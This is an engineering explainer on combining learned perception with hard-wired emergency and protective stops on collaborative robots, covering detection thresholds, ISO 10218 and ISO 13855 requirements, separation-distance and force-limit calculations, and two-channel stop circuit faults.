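# Pairing learned perception with a hard-wired stop in collaborative robots

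## What learned perception, protective stops and emergency stops do

A collaborative robot is an industrial robot that works close to people, usually without a fence. OSHA, the American workplace regulator, uses "collaborative" only for applications that involve direct interaction with workers. Its list of robot hazards includes an arm striking someone or trapping a limb against other equipment. Without a fence, the system needs a way to sense people and a way to stop the arm.

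Collaborative robots increasingly use learned perception, which is software, usually a neural network, trained on data to detect people or objects in sensor readings. Engineers usually add a conventional stop chain that works without machine learning. It consists of a sensor or button, safety logic and the parts that switch the motor power. Engineers often hard-wire this chain, so the stop signal runs through dedicated electrical circuits and bypasses the robot's general software and network.

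In an example setup, a worker at an assembly bench fits covers onto motors while a robot arm within reach drives in the screws. Cameras above the bench feed a neural network that detects people. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam horizontally at shin height and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. If anything large enough comes inside a boundary the engineers have drawn, the scanner's output switches off and the arm stops. A red emergency stop button is mounted on the edge of the bench.

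### What the network outputs

For each camera image, the network produces a list of detections, each consisting of a region of the image, a label such as "person", and a score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the software treats any "person" detection scoring above it as a person. They should interpret the score as a probability only after checking, on images from that workplace, that it matches how often detections are correct. For example, about 90% of detections scored 0.9 should be correct.

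Suppose the detector scores the worker 0.97 when standing upright but 0.38 when kneeling behind a parts trolley. The second score is below the stopping threshold, so the robot keeps moving, which is a missed detection. A coat on a hook scores 0.61 and stops the arm with nobody in danger, which is a false stop. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would detect the kneeling worker but also stop the arm for more coats. As long as the scores for people and coats overlap, no threshold prevents both errors.

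A factory cell in South Korea resembles this bench. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe a two-armed robot that inserted and soldered cables on an electric-motor line for 5 hours and 10 minutes without fencing, finishing 108 motors while workers came and went. A laser sensor in the corner of the cell supplied a cloud of 3D points, and a neural network used them to predict which parts of the surrounding space an obstacle occupied. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when the predicted occupancy of an outer zone passed 0.1%, and stopped when the predicted occupancy of an inner zone passed the same figure. This threshold has the same function as the score threshold at the bench. Lowering it would make the robot react to smaller objects and to more noise.

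Errors of this kind are statistical. Engineers can measure how often a network misses people in a set of test images, but they can rarely predict which person it will miss. That rate also applies only to the scenes in the test. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reprints the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, warns that a model will be wrong if its training data omit important cases. It also describes data drift, in which the inputs a system receives in use come to differ from its training data, for instance because nobody allowed for the seasons. At the bench, the change might be winter jackets, or low sun through a window that was in shade when the engineers collected their images.

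Taking repeated images helps less than one would hope, because the same obstruction can affect all of them. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 300 while a worker kneels for ten seconds, but if a trolley hides the worker, all 300 are misleading in the same way.

### What "deterministic" does and does not promise

Once its training has finished, a network is normally deterministic, meaning that the same image produces the same output. The term therefore does little to distinguish networks from conventional stop circuits, though people who defend those circuits often use it to describe them. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, says that AI models are often deterministic and that their output only seems probabilistic because the surroundings have far more states than anyone can check.

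The real advantage of the button circuit is that it is small. Someone has pressed the button or not; the wire is whole, broken or shorted to another; the contacts open or they have welded shut. An engineer can write down every one of these states and work out what the arm does in each. Nobody can write down every image that a camera might record. (The laser scanner falls somewhere in between, since it contains processors and software of its own, but it answers a much simpler question than "is this a person?")

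A circuit with few states can still fail in two ways. Its parts can wear out or break at random, and engineers can estimate how often from experience with similar parts. It can also fail systematically, because of a mistake. TR 5469 uses the definition in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, under which a systematic failure follows "in a deterministic way" from its cause. Removing it requires a change to the design, manufacture, procedures or the like. For example, engineers might set the scanner's boundary for an arm with a light screwdriver, and a year later someone might fit a heavy gripper that makes the arm take longer to stop. The scanner switches off on time and the wiring works, but the arm still hits the worker, and will do so every time the same situation comes up.

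Mistakes like that are common among the accidents that investigators have studied. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. In 44% of them, the primary cause was an inadequate specification, meaning that the designers had asked for the wrong thing or had not asked for enough (FMLink, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, 2004). The incidents are old, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeated the analysis unchanged from 1995, though the regulator considered the lessons still valid. These case studies cannot give a failure rate for robot stops, but they are a good reason not to assume that a conventional system is correct. Safety hardware can also break. The trade magazine Operations Engineer reports that an engineer entered a machine through a gate whose interlock should have kept the machine still, but the interlock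 had failed and the machine restarted. According to the same article, companies often skip the periodic checks on interlocks and emergency stops.

Engineers guard against some of this breakage with "fail-safe" arrangements, in which the loss of a signal or of power puts the equipment into its tripped state. HSE's *Control systems*, written for chemical plants, recommends them. At the bench, the scanner keeps a current flowing while its field is clear, and the arm may move only while that current flows. A cut cable therefore stops the arm, just as a person stepping in does. A contact that welds shut keeps the current flowing and defeats the scheme, which is one reason designers double the circuit.

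### A button is no substitute for a sensor

Both the button and the scanner stop the arm, and both stops are safety functions. ISO's emergency stop standard, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. IRSST, a workplace safety research institute in Quebec, gives the emergency stop as its example of a safety function. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples of functions that bring a machine to a safe state, in which it can no longer cause the harm in question.

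Emergency stops and protective stops differ in who or what starts them. Under ISO 13850, a single human action starts an emergency stop. It overrides every other function and stays in effect until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. A protective stop starts automatically when a safety sensor or a guard detects that a person is where they should not be. A safety manual for ABB robots, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, describes the usual connection, in which the output of a safety-rated presence sensor goes to a safety input on the robot controller, and that input initiates the protective stop.

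The emergency stop button has no sensor, so it protects the worker at the bench only if somebody notices the danger, knows what to do, can reach the button and presses it in time. Each of these conditions has failed in past robot accidents. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts the death of Robert Williams, whom a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed in a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. Half an hour passed before anyone found his body, so nobody was there to press a button. When a robot arm crushed the Japanese maintenance worker Kenji Urada in 1981, his colleagues watched but did not know how to work the controls or that opening the safety fence would have cut the power.

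A more recent case shows that an emergency stop can work but come too late to prevent injury. Fortune (2023), relaying a report by The Information, describes a robot at Tesla's factory in Austin that pinned an engineer against a surface and drew blood from the engineer's back and arm. Another worker hit an emergency stop, and the engineer got free.

Where a safety function relies on a person to act, HSE's guidance for chemical plants counts that person as part of the safety system and typically assumes that they fail to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, HSE allows a failure rate of one in a hundred at best. Those figures are for a trained operator responding to an alarm. A colleague at the next bench who is busy with other work and has no alarm may well do worse.

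Without the scanner, the worker has only the cameras, the network and the button for protection. Suppose, for illustration, that the network misses one approach in a thousand and a watchful colleague presses the button in time nine times out of ten. If the two failures are independent, the arm keeps moving towards a person in one approach out of ten thousand. When the worker is alone with their back to the arm, the button adds nothing, so the worker depends on learned perception alone and the figure goes back to one in a thousand.

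ISO 13850 calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguarding. The 1996 edition had already described it as a backup (ISO, 1996). Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* likewise requires every robot cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

### How an arm stops, and how engineers grade the stop

Stopping a moving arm takes more than cutting the power. One reader of the Hackaday article, who had programmed industrial robots some 25 years earlier, recalled that cutting power at the button left the machine moving under its own momentum, so the team had to add active braking. There are three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the arm under control, then removes power once it is still. A category 2 stop brakes the arm in the same way but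 leaves the power on while the controller checks that the arm stays still.

On its collaborative arms, Universal Robots makes the emergency stop a category 1 stop and reserves it for emergencies. Its protective stop, which it calls a "safeguard stop", is category 2, and the arm can then resume automatically or wait for a manual reset. The choice makes sense because protective stops happen more often. In the South Korean cell, an operator had to approach the robot roughly every 12 to 15 minutes to load or unload parts, and a full power-down each time would have reduced production. But the category doesn't reliably identify the kind of stop, since the ABB manual allows categories 0 and 1 for both kinds, and a manual for a scanner-and-robot package from the sensor maker SICK, hosted by ManualsHive, allows category 1 for either.

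Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they fail. HSE distinguishes two measures. For a system that has to act no more than about once a year, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. For a system that has to act more often or continuously, they count dangerous failures per hour (PFH). A protective stop that operates several times an hour clearly belongs in the second group. Two scales grade safety functions using these figures and design requirements. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 has performance levels (PL) from a, the lowest, to e. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and its machinery counterpart, IEC 62061, also uses SILs.

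Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists a PFH of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ for the emergency stop, with PL e and SIL 3, and a PFH of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ for the protective stop, with PL d and SIL 2. In a fleet of a thousand such robots running day and night, those rates would mean about one dangerous failure of the emergency stop every four years, and one or two of the protective stop every year. A dangerous failure means that the function could not have stopped the arm, so somebody gets hurt only if they need the stop at that moment.

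The PFH of the emergency stop covers only the equipment from the switch onwards. It leaves out the person who has to press the switch, for whom HSE would assume one failure in ten, so these figures don't show that the button protects people better than the sensor does.

### Layers that do not share a weakness

The standard answer to imperfect protection is defence in depth, which means using several layers arranged so that whatever defeats one does not defeat the next. Layers that share a weakness can fail together. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes the death of a die-casting operator who had finished a week's robotics course three weeks earlier. The cell had a safety rail on two sides and an interlocked opening that would have stopped the robot. The operator went over, through or around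 the rail, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot pinned them against a steel pole. The rail and the interlock both relied on people entering through the proper opening, and no other presence sensor was working. NIOSH recommended backing up interlocks with light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors, which detect a person whichever way they come in. It also recommended posting a second worker who could switch the robot off whenever somebody had to be within its reach.

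Engineers call each path that can trigger the stop a channel. A common-cause failure is an event or mistake that disables more than one channel. HSE lists shared power supplies, shared cable routes, shared surroundings, and maintenance by the same staff using the same procedure as typical causes. The network and the scanner at the bench detect people by different means, which helps, but if both act through the same pair of power switches, a fault there can disable both. HSE notes that the final switching elements are often the least reliable part of a protective system.

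### Three places for the network

The same cameras and network can play very different roles in the bench's safety, depending on what their output can control.

In the most cautious layout, learned perception only improves productivity. The network helps the robot choose its next task or a path that stays out of the worker's way, and the scanner stops the arm exactly as it would without the network. According to *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), speed and separation monitoring, the usual way of slowing or stopping a robot based on its distance from a person, relies on cautious assumptions about how people move and causes unnecessary halts. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) aims to reduce the lost time without changing the safety function. Its method learns which situations tend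 to make the safety system slow the robot, and selects tasks accordingly. If the network at the bench fails to detect the worker and the arm moves toward them, the scanner stops it and the company loses a few seconds.

A bolder layout lets the network stop the arm as well, but not block or release a stop that the scanner has started. If the network misses a person, the worker has the same protection as before, and a false stop only loses time. This resembles the back-up pattern that Egawa and Mariani describe, in which a simpler function built without AI, possibly one that does nothing, backs up the learned component. The network adds protection where the scanner has a gap, for instance when somebody leans over its beam. It can't increase output, because it can only add stops. People may be tempted to recover the lost time by shrinking the scanner's field or speeding up the arm, trusting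 the cameras to detect anyone at risk. The worker's safety then depends on the network, even if the documentation doesn't call it a safety function.

In the boldest layout, learned perception is itself the rated safety function. The arm moves as long as the network detects nobody, and no conventional sensor covers the same danger. This layout offers the large productivity gains, since a network that can distinguish a passing trolley from a reaching hand allows much tighter zones. Kim and colleagues say their neural monitor let them tighten the zones, whereas push-buttons and cruder stop-and-go rules had kept interrupting the work. Their monitor triggers the protective stop, so it acts as a safety function, but they present it as a research prototype and leave certification for later. Five hours without a reported injury is encouraging but a tiny sample, since engineers count failure rates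 in millions of hours.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI along similar lines. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, level D covers AI that has no effect on a safety function because the designers have separated the two well enough. Level C covers AI that sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, including AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. Level A1 covers AI that makes automated decisions inside a safety-related system. The bold layout is plainly A1, and a network that can only add stops fits C. The cautious layout is harder to place. Its network has no authority to stop anything, but the report's own example of level C is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act, and a scheduler does this if it sends the arm towards the worker more or less often.

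Engineers disagree about how much the safety function should rely on learned perception. Some would keep it outside the safety function. It may save time or add stops, but the conventional chain has to be good enough without it. Others would let it perform part of the safety function if its makers restrict where it operates and can show that it works there. A third group argues that a complex learned channel and a simple conventional one can together achieve a higher safety grade than either could alone.

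## What the collaborative robot standards require of a stop

The conventional stop has to meet international standards, which set how reliable each kind of stop must be, how far away a person must be when the arm begins to stop, and how hard a moving arm may touch someone.

### How the standards fit together

ISO 13855, the ISO standard on where to place safeguards, describes three tiers of machinery standards. Type A standards give principles for all machinery. Type B standards deal with one aspect of safety, such as distances, or with one kind of safeguard. Type C standards cover a particular kind of machine. If a type C standard differs from a type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence for machines built to it.

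ISO 10218 is a type C standard for industrial robots, and ISO revised both of its parts in February 2025. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is for robot manufacturers and treats the arm as an incomplete machine. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished installation, which an integrator makes by adding a tool, sensors and a task to the arm.

| Standard | Subject | Question it answers at the bench |
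|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 (type A) | Risk assessment | Which movements could injure the worker, how badly and how likely? |
| ISO 10218-1 (type C) | The robot | Which safety functions must the arm offer? |
| ISO 10218-2 (type C) | Applications and cells | Which of them does the finished bench need, and at what grade? |
| ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 | Reliability grades | Do the scanner, logic and power switches together reach that grade? |
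| ISO 13850 | Emergency stops | How must the red button behave? |
| IEC 60204-1 | Electrical equipment | When does the power go off (stop categories 0, 1 and 2)? |
| ISO 13855 | Positions of safeguards | How far from the arm must the scanner's boundary be? |
| IEC 61496 | Non-contact protective devices | Is the scanner good enough to protect people? |
| IEC TS 62998 | Other safety-related sensors | What about sensors that IEC 61496 doesn't cover? |

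Every standard in the table except IEC TS 62998 is binding because Part 2 lists it as a required reference. That exception matters for cameras. According to ISO 13855, the IEC 61496 family covers light curtains, laser scanners and two camera techniques, reference patterns and stereo vision. Engineers check these devices with a test piece of a specified size, which the device must detect anywhere in its zone. No test piece represents what a neural network learns to recognise as a person. An integrator who wants to use a learned detector as the protective device will therefore probably have to look beyond Part 2's references to IEC TS 62998 and guidance on AI such as TR 5469.

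According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not cover collaborative robotics, and the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 added limits on force, pressure and speed in 2016. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved most of that material into Part 2, which now has clauses on hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Part 1 took over the requirements for what the arm itself must be able to do. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Nelson Shea, who works for Universal Robots and led the committee behind ISO/TS 15066, expects the specification to become a standard of its own eventually and ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

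In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3, 2025) adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026) describes a third part, which American and Canadian experts wrote for companies that use robot cells because the ISO standards leave out those companies' duties. The European Union listed the revised ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard in September 2026.

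### Only an application can be collaborative

Neither part of ISO 10218 uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that collaboration depends on the whole application, so only an application can be assessed as collaborative. Part 1 defines a collaborative task as a portion of the robot's sequence in which the operator and the robot application are in the same safeguarded space. An application is collaborative if it contains at least one such task.

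The distinction matters because much of the danger comes from what the arm carries. ISO contrasts carrying a small hot metal bolt with carrying a large box of paper tissues. At the bench, the integrator assessed the arm with a light screwdriver. If the company later fits a deburring blade, the arm still has the same certificate, but nobody has shown that a person can work safely beside it with the new tool fitted.

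The finished installation is called a robot cell. Nelson Shea stresses that it doesn't need a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead. The standard applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it doesn't cover a robot serving coffee in a station.

Part 1 sorts the arms themselves into two classes. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by standards-committee member Matthias Umbreit, describes Class I as very weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment. Their safety functions usually need only PL b, and Part 1 includes a test for the maximum force they can exert. Class II covers all other robots, which Umbreit expects to be the vast majority. An arm's class doesn't determine whether its application is collaborative. A Class II arm can share a space with people if the safeguards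 are good enough. A Class I arm holding a scalpel would still need a careful assessment.

### Why the sensor has a higher grade than the button

Under the 2011 edition, nearly every safety function had to reach PL d with a category 3 structure, meaning that a single fault must not disable the function. These structural categories are separate from the stop categories. The new edition gives each listed safety function its own default grade. In ISO 10218-2, the default is PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop, and PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop, reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s) and the enabling function. The enabling function is a switch that a technician holds while working close to the arm, and releasing it triggers a protective stop.

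An integrator can depart from a default, but only after a fuller risk assessment with more paperwork. In SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), Markus Bechtel, an engineer at the sensor maker, lists the factors in such an assessment: how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether people could avoid it. Integrators should treat the annex containing the grades as a requirement because ISO's table of contents marks it as normative, although IBF Solutions describes it as informative, or advisory.

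The emergency stop has a lower required grade (PL c) than the protective stop (PL d), partly because people depend on it less often. If a protective stop fails in a cell like the South Korean one, somebody will probably need it within a quarter of an hour. An emergency stop may go unused for a year, so a routine test has a fair chance of finding the fault first. PL c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, and PL d allows up to one. In a fleet of a thousand robots running day and night, protective stops could therefore fail about 26 times a year at PL c and about nine times at PL d, and in nearly every case someone would soon need the failed stop.

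The other reason is that the circuit is seldom the part of an emergency stop most likely to fail. Suppose a company tests the button once a year and a fault stays hidden until the next test. The circuit would be out of order about 1.3% of the time on average at the worst failure rate PL c allows, and about 0.4% at the worst rate for PL d. If the person pressing the button fails one time in ten, which is HSE's figure, raising the circuit from PL c to PL d reduces the total chance of failure only from roughly 11% to a little over 10%.

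Designers follow the same order of importance in practice. Ding, Cui and colleagues built a cell at Siemens in which a light curtain's protective stop provides the main protection and the emergency stop only supplements it (*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, 2026). Manufacturers may still exceed the default performance level, as Doosan does with an emergency stop rated PL e, two grades above it.

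To grade a whole safety function, engineers divide it into detection, evaluation and reaction, estimate each part's rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH), and add the rates. The estimates depend on how much redundancy the circuit has, how long its parts last, what share of dangerous faults its self-tests catch, and how well it resists common-cause failures. Ding and colleagues reproduce Siemens's figures for an emergency stop with a button, a safety controller and two power contactors. Under ISO 13849-1, the three parts contribute 0.9, 5.0 and 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about 7.4 together. Under IEC 62061, the total for the same equipment is 12.4. Both totals qualify for the top machinery grades, PL e and SIL 3, but the gap between them is a good reason to treat the figures as approximate.

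Because the frequencies add, reliable parts can't compensate for an unreliable one. If a detector that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years of continuous running) feeds the same controller and contactors, the function drops to PL a, the lowest grade.

The revision also requires a third kind of stop, the normal stop, for occasions such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, one aim is to keep people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. The normal stop must also be safe. For instance, it must not make the arm drop its load.

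Stop categories still apply alongside the grades. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. A protective stop can also be category 2, but then a further safety function must check that the powered arm stays still. The 2011 standard called this a "safety-rated monitored stop" and counted it as a form of collaborative operation. A3 notes that it is now called "monitored standstill", and Part 2 now lists it among the general safety functions.

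### Speed and separation monitoring

A protective stop that acts only at a fixed boundary wastes time, because the arm runs at full speed until someone crosses the boundary and then halts completely. Speed and separation monitoring slows the arm as a person approaches. ISO 13855:2024 calls this speed and separation control and defines it as keeping the required distance by changing the machine's speed, its path or both.

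A simple version uses a scanner with two fields. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the inner field is the protective field, with its boundary at distance d₀, and the outer one is a warning field that reaches to d₁. The robot runs at its nominal speed while the warning field is clear and stops when someone enters the protective field. Between the two, the speed rises in a straight line with the person's distance d:

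speed = nominal speed × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

With boundaries at 2 m and 4 m, the arm slows to half speed when a person is 3 m away. The paper presents a camera system that tracks where people stand over time, builds a heat map, and proposes new speeds and fields for the scanner. The cameras' measurements can therefore influence where the conventional stop takes effect, although the cameras don't stop the arm themselves. Someone has to check any proposed field against the required distance before using it, as they would a field an engineer had drawn by hand.

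### How far away a person has to be

The required distance depends on how far a person can get while the arm is stopping. Ding and colleagues use the formula in its older form:

S = K·T + C

S is the minimum distance between the edge of the sensor's detection zone and the hazard. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard fixes at 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. T is the total time from the sensor's reaction until the danger has ended. C allows for how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts.

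Suppose the scanner and safety logic at the bench take 100 ms to respond and the arm takes another 300 ms to stop. T is then 0.4 s, and a person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 1,600 × 0.4 = 640 mm in that time. The scanner detects people at shin height, so someone may already be reaching over the boundary when it detects them. If C is 1,200 mm to allow for this, the boundary must be at least 640 + 1,200 = 1,840 mm from the hazard.

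For a vertical light curtain, Ding and colleagues give C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With d = 30 mm, C is 128 mm and the total is 768 mm, more than a metre less than the scanner needs for the same arm.

With any sensor, every extra 100 ms of processing moves the boundary out by 1,600 × 0.1 = 160 mm. Suppose the bench's cameras took over the protective stop, and the software waited for a person to appear in three consecutive images instead of one, to avoid stopping for coats. At 30 images a second, the two additional images take 67 ms and add 107 mm. A network that needs 200 ms more than the scanner would add 320 mm. Slow processing in learned perception therefore cancels part of the benefit of tighter zones.

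T must also be a worst-case value. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains that engineers may calculate T or take the longest of ten measurements. Ten measurements may be enough for a brake, but they could easily miss the worst delay in software on a general-purpose computer, where an occasional image takes far longer to process than the rest.

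In the humanoid cell at Siemens, several delays add up before the robot stops. The light curtain reacts in 11 ms, the input module takes up to 10 ms and the safety controller up to 40 ms. A wireless link normally adds 30 to 39 ms. The robot takes up to 20 ms to receive the command and then 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 s, during which a person walks 1.76 m. That total appears to include only the link's normal delay. The link can take up to 192 ms before the system times out and stops the robot, which would bring the total to nearly 1.3 s and the walking distance to about 2 m.

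ISO replaced the formula in November 2024. In the new edition of ISO 13855, as Pilz sets it out, the distance is

S = K·T + D_DS + Z

D_DS replaces C. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, engineers now consider whether a person walking straight at a detection zone could reach over, through or under it. Z allows for conditions at the particular installation, including measurement errors, reflections and weakening brakes. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) also lists these allowances for how a sensor measures among the main additions. If Z is 100 mm at the bench and the reaching allowance stays the same, the boundary moves out to 1,940 mm.

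Both formulas so far assume that the hazard stays in one place. When the arm itself can move towards the person, the 2024 edition adds a term for its travel:

S = K·T + D_DS + S_M + Z

S_M = v₀·T − (d/2)·t_m² + (a/2)·t_s²

Here v₀ is the arm's speed at the start, d its deceleration (no longer the size of an object), t_m the braking time, a the acceleration it might still have, and t_s the time the safety control system takes to respond. If the arm at the bench approaches at its top speed of 500 mm/s, a is zero. If it then brakes evenly over 0.3 s, it travels 50 mm before the brakes act and 75 mm while they do, so S_M is 125 mm and S rises to 2,065 mm. A further 100 ms of processing now adds 210 mm to S, because the person and the arm both keep moving during the delay.

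ISO/TS 15066 divides the same distance into the person's movement, the robot's movement before braking, the robot's stopping distance, the intrusion allowance C, and one margin each for errors in locating the person and the robot. If the arm decelerates at a constant rate, the robot's movement before braking and its stopping distance add up to S_M, so the formulas agree.

The choice of K, the assumed approach speed, can matter more than the choice of formula. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applied the ISO/TS 15066 formula to a small robot arm and assumed that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s, given the size of the workspace. With the paper's other values and constant deceleration, the separation distance is about 35 cm. It would be 53 cm at the standard walking speed and 63 cm at the standard speed for a reaching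 arm. People around a small table mostly move slowly, but a startled person may move a hand faster than 0.8 m/s.

The standard speeds in ISO 13855 don't cover running, jumping or falling, and the standard applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the bench's 0.4 s, almost twice the 640 mm the formula allows for.

ISO 10218-2 appeared three months after the new ISO 13855 but cites the 2010 edition by date, and under ISO's rules only the cited edition of a dated reference applies. Part 2 has its own binding annex on the distance for speed and separation monitoring, but for an ordinary fixed scanner, an integrator who follows Part 2 exactly uses the older formula. Calculating the distance with both formulas and using the larger result would be a sensible precaution.

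A robot that knows a person's exact distance can use the relation in reverse, to find the fastest speed at which it may approach. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses it this way to plan paths. If the arm brakes evenly at a rate a after a reaction time T_r, and the person approaches at v_h, the limit is

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

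If a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s², and C is 0.1 m, the arm may approach at up to 0.69 m/s when the person is 1 m away and up to 0.25 m/s when they are 0.5 m away. The arm must be stationary by the time the person is 0.26 m away.

This calculation assumes that the person keeps walking at the same speed. The control method in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* also uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close they will come to the robot while it stops. That should prevent some needless halts, such as when the person is already slowing down. But an error in measuring the acceleration could make the predicted gap too large, a risk that using a fixed worst-case speed avoids.

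### Power and force limiting

With power and force limiting, a moving arm may touch a person, as long as the contact is too gentle to injure them. IBF Solutions explains that the limits differ between quasi-static contact, where the arm clamps a body part such as a hand against something, and transient contact, where the arm pushes a body part that can move away. The limits on pressure matter most for sharp edges, and the limits on force matter most for broad or padded surfaces.

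For transient contact, engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. The path-planning paper treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k and a maximum permitted force F_max. Compressing the spring to that force takes an energy of F_max²/2k, so the collision may transfer no more than that. The resulting speed limit is

v_max = F_max / √(μ·k), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

Here m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and of the body part. As an illustration, a permitted force of 150 N, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, and a 0.6 kg hand with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m give a speed limit of about 0.73 m/s. For a 40 kg trunk with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the limit falls to 0.34 m/s at the same permitted force, because the trunk recoils less than a hand does. The formula doesn't cover a hand trapped against the bench, where the motors can keep pushing after the impact.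 It also has no pressure term, so a screwdriver tip might exceed the pressure limit at a speed that would be fine for a padded arm.

Power and force limiting doesn't require the robot to detect anyone in advance, so the bench's neural network could miss the worker completely without making the contact any harder. However, the arm has to move slowly even when nobody is near. Bechtel recommends combining the two methods, using a protective field to switch the robot to its reduced mode only when a person approaches. SICK sells the sensors for this, but the reasoning is sound, since the contact limits matter only when there is somebody to touch.

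In the combined arrangement, the arm can exceed the contact limits when a sensor signals that the area is clear. If the network provides that signal, it is performing a safety function and needs a grade.

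## The case for keeping learned perception outside the safety function

Many machinery safety engineers would rather keep the network out of the safety function. They want the claim that the bench is safe to rest entirely on conventional parts, with learned perception used only to make the robot more useful. When they assess whether the bench is safe enough, they assume that the network could send the arm anywhere at any moment. Egawa and Mariani list this arrangement, in which a safety function without AI guards equipment that AI controls, as one of the three uses that TR 5469 covers.

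Ding and colleagues applied the same rule in their humanoid cell at Siemens. Their robot stops when its LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, detects an obstacle nearby. They left this stop out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level, its independence or its diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous faults that self-tests catch. They don't describe the obstacle stop as a learned system, so the rule applies to any component that lacks this evidence, not only to neural networks. Engineers already have this evidence for buttons, safety relays and power switches.

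### From the button to the motor

The stop circuit at the bench has few enough parts to trace from end to end. Suppose it copies the two-channel emergency stop in Siemens' *SIRIUS Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014).

The red button contains two electrical contacts, each in its own loop of wire, and current flows through both loops while the arm is allowed to run. Pressing the button mechanically forces the contacts apart, even if one has welded shut, and the button then latches in the pressed position. The laser scanner has two electronic outputs instead of contacts, and both switch off when someone enters its field. Downstream of the button and scanner, the emergency stop and the protective stop can use the same equipment.

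Both loops lead to a safety relay, a small unit that does little except check its inputs and switch its outputs. If either loop loses its current, the relay switches off. It also checks for a short circuit between the two loops. If a trolley crushes the cable, the wires inside may touch, and current from one loop can then keep the other live after its switch contact has opened. Relays commonly detect this by sending different test pulses around each loop and checking whether any appear in the wrong one. On larger machines, a safety controller, which is a computer built and certified for safety functions, does the relay's work in software.

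The relay's outputs feed two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches. An electromagnet holds each one closed against a spring, so it opens when the electromagnet loses current. The contactors are in series in the motor's power supply, so either can cut the power alone. In Siemens's circuit they cut it immediately, which is a category 0 stop. For a category 1 stop, the relay would signal the robot controller to brake the arm. The relay would then open the contactors after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm had slowed down.

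Releasing the emergency stop button doesn't restart the arm. Somebody has to press a separate reset button, and the relay first checks that both of the stop button's contacts have closed again and that both contactors have opened. For an emergency stop at PL e, Siemens requires a "monitored start", in which the relay responds only when the reset signal changes, so a taped-down reset button has no effect.

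### When a wire breaks or a contactor welds

The main faults in this circuit have the following effects.

| Fault | Can the arm still stop? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A wire in one button loop breaks | Yes, it stops at once | The relay blocks the reset until someone repairs the wire |
| The two button loops touch | Yes, it stops at once | The relay blocks the reset |
| The electricity supply fails | Yes, both contactors open | The arm stays still until someone resets it |
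| One contactor welds shut | Yes, the other contactor cuts the power | The relay blocks the next start |
| Both contactors weld shut | No | The arm keeps its power when someone needs the stop |

The relay detects a weld using an extra contact on each contactor, called a mirror contact, which cannot close while a main contact is closed. Before each start, the relay sends a small current through both mirror contacts. If a main contact has welded, its mirror contact stays open, the current doesn't return, and the arm can't start. ABB describes a similar check in an example for its safety controllers, where an error in either contactor keeps the safety output off.

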